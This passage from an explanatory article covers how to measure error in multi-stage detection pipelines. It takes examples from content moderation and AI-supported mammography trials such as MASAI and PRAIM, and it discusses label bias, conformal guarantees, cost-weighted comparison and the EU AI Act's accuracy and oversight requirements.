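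Outsiders can't verify the results, because Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence secret for sensitive policies. Prevalence also differs from recall, because it would fall if people posted fewer violations and it leaves out violations that the platform removed before anyone saw them.

### When the reference label is wrong

All of these estimates compare the machine with a reference label, which can be wrong. Labeling mistakes that are independent of the machine's mistakes usually make a system look worse than it is. If the annotators in the Bluesky audit had wrongly judged 1% of the harmless posts unsafe, about 10 of their 27 unsafe posts would have been mistakes, and Bluesky's recall would have been 35% instead of the measured 22%.

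Mistakes that depend on the test under evaluation are more dangerous because they can make the test look better. Medical studies often use a strong reference test for patients with a positive result and a weaker one for the rest, which leads to differential verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of lung scans for blood clots, in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had an angiogram, the best available test. The researchers counted the other 74 as healthy if they showed no sign of a clot during follow-up.

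*Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) calculates how large the error can be when one screening test follows another. Its model is based on a trial in which women with cancer in one breast had a mammogram of the other, followed by an MRI if the mammogram found nothing. Women who tested positive on either had a biopsy. Those who tested negative on both counted as healthy unless a cancer was found another way, such as during preventive surgery.

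With Ringham and colleagues' figures, the mammogram finds 690 of every 1,000 cancers and leaves 310 for the MRI scan, which finds 220 and misses 90. Only 9 of those 90 are discovered, and the other 81 women are counted as healthy. Researchers would therefore calculate that MRI found 220 of 229 cancers, or 96%, when it actually found 71% of the 310 that reached it. Used alone on all women, MRI would have found 86% of cancers, and Ringham and colleagues report a bias of 12% relative to that figure. For judging the second stage of a pipeline, the gap between 96% and 71% is more relevant. Longer follow-up can reveal more of the missed cancers. In another trial they cite, both screening tests missed the same 81 of 335 cancers, and the researchers learned of these only because they had planned an extra follow-up period.

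A moderation platform makes the same mistake if it runs a second classifier on the posts the first one cleared and counts as violations only the posts that at least one of the two flagged. A related problem arises when measuring reviewers. Suppose a machine highlights a quoted slur in each of 100 harmless news reports, and a reviewer wrongly condemns 20 of them. The senior reviewer who supplies the reference labels sees the same highlights and wrongly condemns 15 of the same 20. According to those labels, only 85 of the posts are harmless and the first reviewer condemned five of them, an error rate of 6% instead of 20%. The machine also looks better, because 15 of its false alarms now count as correct.

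### Blind review and expert panels

To avoid this, a second reviewer can judge a random sample of the same cases without seeing the machine's output or the first decision. The sample has to include both posts that reviewers cleared and posts they removed. In the example, the reviewers clear 979 posts, 72 of them violations, and remove 696, about 48 of them harmless. If the second reviewers were always right, blind review of 200 posts from each group would find about 15 wrongly cleared posts and 14 wrongful removals. Errors are much easier to find in these groups than among the unreviewed posts because they are far more common.

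Platforms can save effort by sending a post to a third person only when the first two reviewers disagree, as Singh and colleagues did. But if both reviewers make the same mistake, the third person never sees the post. Sending some of the posts they agree on as well would show how often this happens.

A panel of experts can supply better labels than one reviewer, especially if its members decide separately before they discuss a case. Dobi and colleagues compared the majority vote of three human reviewers with a single reviewer, using experts' labels as the truth. The majority vote's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 3.4 points higher in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another. A platform that scored its reviewers against one colleague's labels would therefore count some of that colleague's errors against them.

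Adding annotators doesn't help if they all lack the same information. In the Bluesky audit, annotators agreed with 90.9% of the labels on posts that started a conversation but only 71.5% of those on replies, which they read without the posts being answered. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct decisions by moderators who could see the whole exchange. People disagree about other cases even with full context. Each news comment that Wei and colleagues used had at least ten annotators and counted as toxic if half of them said so. Requiring more agreement would reduce the number of comments counted as toxic and change the recall of any filter, so interpreting a recall figure requires knowing the level of agreement used.

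### Combining machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses machine labels to reduce the number of human labels without assuming that the machine is right. A model labels all *N* posts, and people label a random *n* of them. If *f*(*x*) is the model's label for a post and *y* the human one, both 0 or 1, the estimated share of violations is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j-f(x_j)\bigr)$$

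The estimate starts with the model's own answer and corrects it by the average difference between people's labels and the model's. As long as people's labels are right, the estimate is right on average, however bad the model is. The model's quality affects only how precise the estimate is, which depends on how often the model and people disagree.

If the language model with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate labelled all 98,325 unreviewed posts, the platform would need about 13,000 human labels to estimate the number of violations to within 20%, compared with 25,000 without the model. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same formula would require about 54,000, so the platform would do better to ignore the model. A more careful version multiplies the model's labels by a weight in both parts of the formula. With the best weight in this case, about 0.2, the platform would need about 21,500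 human labels.

The platform can save far more by choosing which posts people check. People could check all 350 posts that the better model flags and find the 252 real violations among them. That leaves 28 violations among nearly 98,000 other posts. By the standard formula, a random sample of 3,250 of those would be enough, for a total of only 3,600 human labels. But this sample would contain about one violation, and each violation found would count as 30, so the estimated total would be 252, 282 or 312 if people found none, one or two. The formula's normal approximation is unreliable with so few cases, and a cautious platform would label several times as many posts.

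The saving also depends on the model catching 90% of the violations that the rest of the pipeline missed. A language model may well miss the same coded abuse that the classifier missed. If it caught only half of the 280 violations, its count would be 238, which is close to the truth only because false alarms would offset most of the misses. A random sample of 3,250 posts that the model had cleared would contain about five violations, enough to show that it was missing far more than expected.

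## Judging the whole pipeline

A team can evaluate its pipeline by measuring each stage separately and calculating the overall error rate, or by running the whole pipeline and counting its final errors. The calculation is quick and works even before the pipeline exists, but it relies on assumptions about how the stages interact. Counting final errors avoids those assumptions, but it can take years and the result applies only to the pipeline that ran.

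### Guarantees that add up

Conformal prediction, which Saka used to decide which legal cases to escalate, can also limit the share of violations that a stage misses. Suppose a platform has 99 labelled violations, drawn at random from those that reach the classifier. It sorts them by score and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new violation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The classifier misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, which has a 5% chance. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, but it doesn't limit how many harmless posts are flagged. A bad model will need a low threshold and will flag many of them.

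The calibration set must contain only violations, because when 1% of posts are violations, even a classifier that never flagged anything would meet a 95% guarantee over all posts.

Limits of this kind add across stages. If the pipeline loses a violation, at least one stage must have lost it, so with $\varepsilon_i$ for the share that stage *i* may miss,

$$\Pr(\text{pipeline misses a violation})\le \varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3$$

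Three stages that each miss at most 5% of all violations miss at most 15% together, however their errors overlap. If each 5% limit applies only to the violations that reach that stage, the combined limit is slightly lower, at 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%, and this doesn't require independence either.

But a limit established on one set of cases may not hold on another. Suppose a vendor calibrates a classifier on a set of violations, 20% of which are hard. The classifier misses 1% of the easy ones and 21% of the hard ones, or 5% overall. If half of the violations that reach it on the platform are hard, it will miss 11%. With 5% losses at each of the other two stages, the pipeline could lose almost 20% of violations, even though the vendor's test was sound.

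The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the platform could have drawn. With only 99 violations, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. A stricter version, the PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee, lowers the threshold until the limit holds with a stated confidence, such as 90%. The chances of failure add too, so three 90% guarantees hold together with at least 70% confidence. Reviewers have no threshold to adjust, so the platform has to measure their miss rate.

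*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) combines two guarantees for a system that retrieves passages and has a language model answer questions from them. The system keeps every passage that scores above a calibrated threshold. For each one, the model writes 30 answers, and software groups those with the same meaning. Each group's share of the 30 answers serves as the model's confidence, and a second threshold determines which groups to keep. The final set contains every answer kept for any passage.

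Suppose the relevant passage is missing for at most 5% of questions, and the correct answer is missing for at most 5% when the model has that passage. The correct answer is then missing from the final set of answers for at most 10% of questions, because the other passages can only add answers. The 10% limit holds however it is split between the two steps, but some splits produce smaller sets. Searching for a good split made the sets 16.2% smaller on average at the two strictest settings.

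In tests with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two older models, the sets met the guarantee on average. They often exceeded it, because the models sometimes answered correctly without the relevant passage. But at the 90% level, GPT-3.5's sets averaged 6 to 13 different answers, depending on the dataset, so someone must still choose among them if the pipeline has to give one answer. When asked who starred in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland, the system returned the correct answer, James Mason, along with Lady Gaga, Danny Kaye, Sid Luft and Garland herself.

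The tests also used only questions that the system could answer. For each one, the search had ranked the relevant passage in its top 20, and the model could produce a correct answer within 30 attempts. If 70% of real questions met both conditions, a 90% guarantee would assure a correct answer for only 63% of all real questions. Li and colleagues suggest retrieving more passages or allowing "I do not know" as a member of the set. Allowing "I do not know" makes the guarantee easier to meet but less useful.

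### Which stage repays improvement

A platform that limits total losses still has to decide which stage to improve. In the example of 100,000 posts, the pipeline's recall is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 64.8%. Raising the classifier's recall from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase the pipeline's recall to 72.9%, while raising retrieval's recall from 0.9 to 1 would increase it to 72%. Raising a stage's recall from *a* to *b* multiplies the pipeline's recall by *b*/*a*, so an increase of ten percentage points helps most at the stage with the lowest recall.

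These figures assume that later stages handle the additional violations as well as they handle the others, which may be too optimistic. The better classifier would flag 90 more violations, which would probably be harder to recognise. If reviewers recognised only 60% of those, the total would be 70.2%. Perfect retrieval would add 100 violations. If the classifier caught only 30 of them, the total would be 67.5%.

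Recall also leaves out wrongful removals and the reviewers' time. Expected cost includes all three. Let π be the prevalence, *R* the pipeline's recall, *F* the share of harmless posts it removes and *E* the share of posts it sends to reviewers. With $c_M$, $c_W$ and $c_R$ for the costs of a missed violation, a wrongful removal and a review, the expected cost per post is

$$c_M\,\pi(1-R)+c_W(1-\pi)F+c_R\,E$$

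The table compares four improvements under two sets of costs, expressed as multiples of the cost of one review. In set A, a missed violation and a wrongful removal each cost 20. In set B, a missed violation costs 5 and a wrongful removal costs 50.

| Change to the pipeline | Missed violations | Wrongful removals | Reviews | Total cost, set A | Total cost, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 352 | 48 | 1,675 | 9,670 | 5,823 |
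| Classifier recall rises to 90% | 271 | 48 | 1,765 | 8,140 | 5,508 |
| Retrieval finds every violation | 280 | 48 | 1,755 | 8,310 | 5,543 |
| Classifier wrongly flags half as many posts | 352 | 24 | 1,198 | 8,715 | 4,151 |
| Reviewers wrongly confirm half as many posts | 352 | 24 | 1,675 | 9,193 | 4,629 |

Under set A, the best improvement is higher classifier recall, and under set B it is fewer false flags. A platform doesn't need exact costs to choose between these two. If a wrongful removal costs as much as 20 reviews, higher recall is the better choice whenever a missed violation costs more than about 13 reviews. The platform should also subtract the price of the improvement from its benefit. Under set A, the better classifier is worth about 1,530 reviews for every 100,000 posts.

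A platform can often raise recall by lowering the classifier's threshold, but this also flags more harmless posts. Under set A, raising recall from 80% to 90% is worthwhile only if the share of harmless posts flagged stays below about 9%. If that share rose from 5% to 15% for the same gain in recall, the total cost would increase from 9,670 to 11,960.

### A single trust score

A weighted trust score, which multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results, gives managers the single number they may want, but it can hide a weak stage. Strong stages raise the average, whereas the pipeline's overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. Suppose a platform averages the recall of its three stages. The example pipeline (90%, 80% and 90%) scores 87% and finds 64.8% of violations. A pipeline with 60% recall at retrieval and 100% at the other two stages also scores 87% but finds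 only 60% of violations. If retrieval found nothing, the pipeline would find no violations, but two perfect later stages would still give it a score of 67%.

Averaging end-to-end measures can also hide important differences. The example pipeline has a recall of 65% and a precision of 93%, which average 79%. A pipeline with 85% recall and 73% precision has the same average, but it removes 200 more violations and about 264 more harmless posts. A platform's choice between them should depend on how it weighs missed violations against wrongly removed posts.

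A score that includes measures of individual stages can fall when the pipeline improves. When the example platform loosened retrieval, the pipeline's recall rose by 3.6 percentage points, but the classifier's precision fell by 15. A score that weighted the two equally would make the change look harmful.

There is still a reasonable case for a single number. Someone has to choose between pipelines that are good in different ways, and that choice implies weights even if nobody writes them down. Publishing the weights lets other people dispute specific values. A single score also makes it easier to rank many designs or trigger an alarm when something changes.

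Expected cost is itself a weighted sum, but it applies its weights to final outcomes and reviews, so strong results at one stage can't hide losses at another. Its weights are also easy to interpret, because they represent how many reviews the platform would accept to avoid an error. A harm the platform won't trade off, such as a large gap between groups, is better handled as a separate limit than as another term in the sum.

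### What MASAI measured

A model's accuracy on its own is a poor predictor of how a screening programme will perform. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of models reading mammograms alone. The average AUROC was 0.89, but they estimate that it could range from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. They also regard AUROC as a poor summary for screening because it averages over thresholds that no programme would use.

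The Swedish MASAI trial compared two whole pipelines by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* lists 53,043 women in the AI-supported group and 52,872 in the group with the usual two radiologists. The AI routed examinations and supported detection, but at least one radiologist still read every examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the trial's previously published detection results. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the machine and 5.0 without it (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with the machine. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

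Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't necessarily mean missing fewer dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

Interval cancers reveal what a pipeline missed without anyone rechecking all the women it cleared. A missed cancer that grows fast enough will come to a doctor's attention, whether the machine, a radiologist or a panel missed it. However, some interval cancers begin after the examination, and a slow-growing cancer that screening missed may not be found until a later round. Content moderation has no equivalent measure. A missed post may never come to the platform's attention, so platforms need random audit samples.

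Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the machine and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's protocol accepted a rate up to 20% higher with the machine, so the result showed that the new pipeline was not unacceptably worse. Whether the machine reduced interval cancers remains uncertain, because the data are consistent with 35% fewer to 18% more. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) nevertheless lists reduced interval cancer rates among its key takeaways.

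Encouragingly, fewer of the interval cancers were invasive with the machine (75 against 89), and fewer were in the larger size categories (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, without claiming to rule out chance.

The machine group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers during follow-up. Some of the additional cancers may have been ones that the next screening round would have found, and others may never have caused symptoms. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

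This also affects how to interpret the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found by screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds. If the machine had found its additional cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, accounting for about two-thirds of the improvement.

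The trial directly measured missed cancers, false alarms and readings, the three quantities in the cost formula. With the machine, the point estimate of the interval cancer rate was no higher, specificity was the same and radiologists had less reading. On these figures, the new pipeline is better for any reasonable choice of weights, although a full comparison would also include the software's price and any overdiagnosis.

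### When radiologists choose which cases get the machine

PRAIM, a German study, was larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 sites. For each examination, the two radiologists chose whether to use an AI-supported viewer, and the examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them did.

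The viewer labelled clearly unsuspicious examinations as "normal". Its safety net displayed a warning if a radiologist cleared an examination that the machine had classified as highly suspicious. The radiologist could then accept or reject the warning.

The radiologists' choice of viewer sometimes depended on the machine's output. They could see the "normal" label in their work list before choosing, and some read the normal examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. In the AI group, 59.4% of examinations had a "normal" label, compared with 53.3% in the control group. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore be misleading, because the control group had a higher proportion of the examinations likely to show a cancer.

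The researchers learned of this during data collection and changed their analysis plan. They weighted the data to balance the two groups on which pair of radiologists read each examination and whether the machine had labelled it normal.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
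| Women recalled, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The weighting more than doubled the relative gain in detection and turned a large increase in recalls into a small decrease. The correction may well be right, since the results barely changed when the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other factors, and the difference was only 0.8% in a test with a placebo in place of the machine. But the confidence interval for that test ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so bias could still explain a good part of the gain. Random assignment would have made this correction unnecessary.

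Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings the safety net displayed, and 204 of the accepted warnings led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some. The 1,156 rejected warnings are harder to assess, because radiologists may have prevented needless recalls or dismissed real cancers.

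Follow-up data could help settle this, but PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers. They matter more because, of the roughly one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women, 0.6 was an early form still confined to the milk ducts, and only some of these would become dangerous.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Their model predicted that radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read and that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. This prediction, which they did not test by running the pipeline, accounts for the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found despite a "normal" label, but not for cancers that both the radiologists and the machine missed.

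PRAIM's 119 radiologists worked as they normally would, with equipment from five manufacturers, so its results may apply more widely than those from a more controlled setting. However, some of its researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

Ciurescu and colleagues pooled the results separately by type of study. Detection was 22% higher with AI in five non-randomised studies (95% confidence interval 8% to 37%) and 13% higher in three randomised or paired studies (−17% to +55%). Confounding would produce this pattern, as they point out, but the pattern is only weak evidence of it. The first interval lies entirely within the second, and MASAI, a randomised trial, found a gain of 29%.

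### What a trial leaves open

A trial could separate the effects of MASAI's routing and its detection support by randomly assigning women to four groups: neither feature, routing alone, detection support alone, or both. But if each feature contributed half of MASAI's gain in detection, measuring each contribution as reliably as MASAI measured the total would take about four times as many women, or more than 400,000. It would take even more if the benefit of one feature depended on the other.

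The results also apply to particular versions of the software. MASAI enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. By the time a trial reports its most important outcome, hospitals may be using a different model. The vendor updated the AI models three times during the roughly 20 months of PRAIM, so the study's figures are an average over several versions and don't show whether any one update helped or did harm.

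No programme can run a trial of 100,000 women for every update, but it could test the new version on stored examinations from an earlier trial. MASAI's AI group contains about 420 known cancers, including those diagnosed between screening rounds, so the test would show which cancers the new version scores lower than the old one did. It wouldn't show how radiologists respond to the new scores and marks. The programme could use the stored examinations to predict the effect on the whole pipeline, then introduce the update at a few randomly chosen sites and compare recalls, cancers found and reading time.

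### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight (Article 14) and accuracy (Article 15). According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the Act also requires risk management, record keeping and transparency. Human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain despite these other requirements.

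*Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must deliver the system so that they can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of the machine's errors people must catch. A reviewer could know about automation bias, have an override button and still approve most wrong outputs. For evidence that oversight is effective, a regulator could ask for the share of wrong outputs that people correct and the share of correct outputs that they override, both measured under normal working conditions.

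The rule is stricter for some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. This is a both-positive rule. Even if the two people work separately, they may make the same mistake because they are looking at the same poor photograph.

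*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's lifetime. Providers must state that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article gives no numbers and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Neither article explicitly requires an end-to-end measure. The provider of the example's classifier could correctly declare a sensitivity of 80%, even though a customer who used it between retrieval and human review would find only 64.8% of violations. But Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. This gives regulators a reason to ask how a model performs within a pipeline, though the provider may not know how each customer will use it.

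These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the law in July 2026 to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. According to the National Law Review, examples include systems used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the original date was 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. This group would normally include breast-screening software.

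Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, a model update could therefore bring them under the requirements if it counts as a significant design change.
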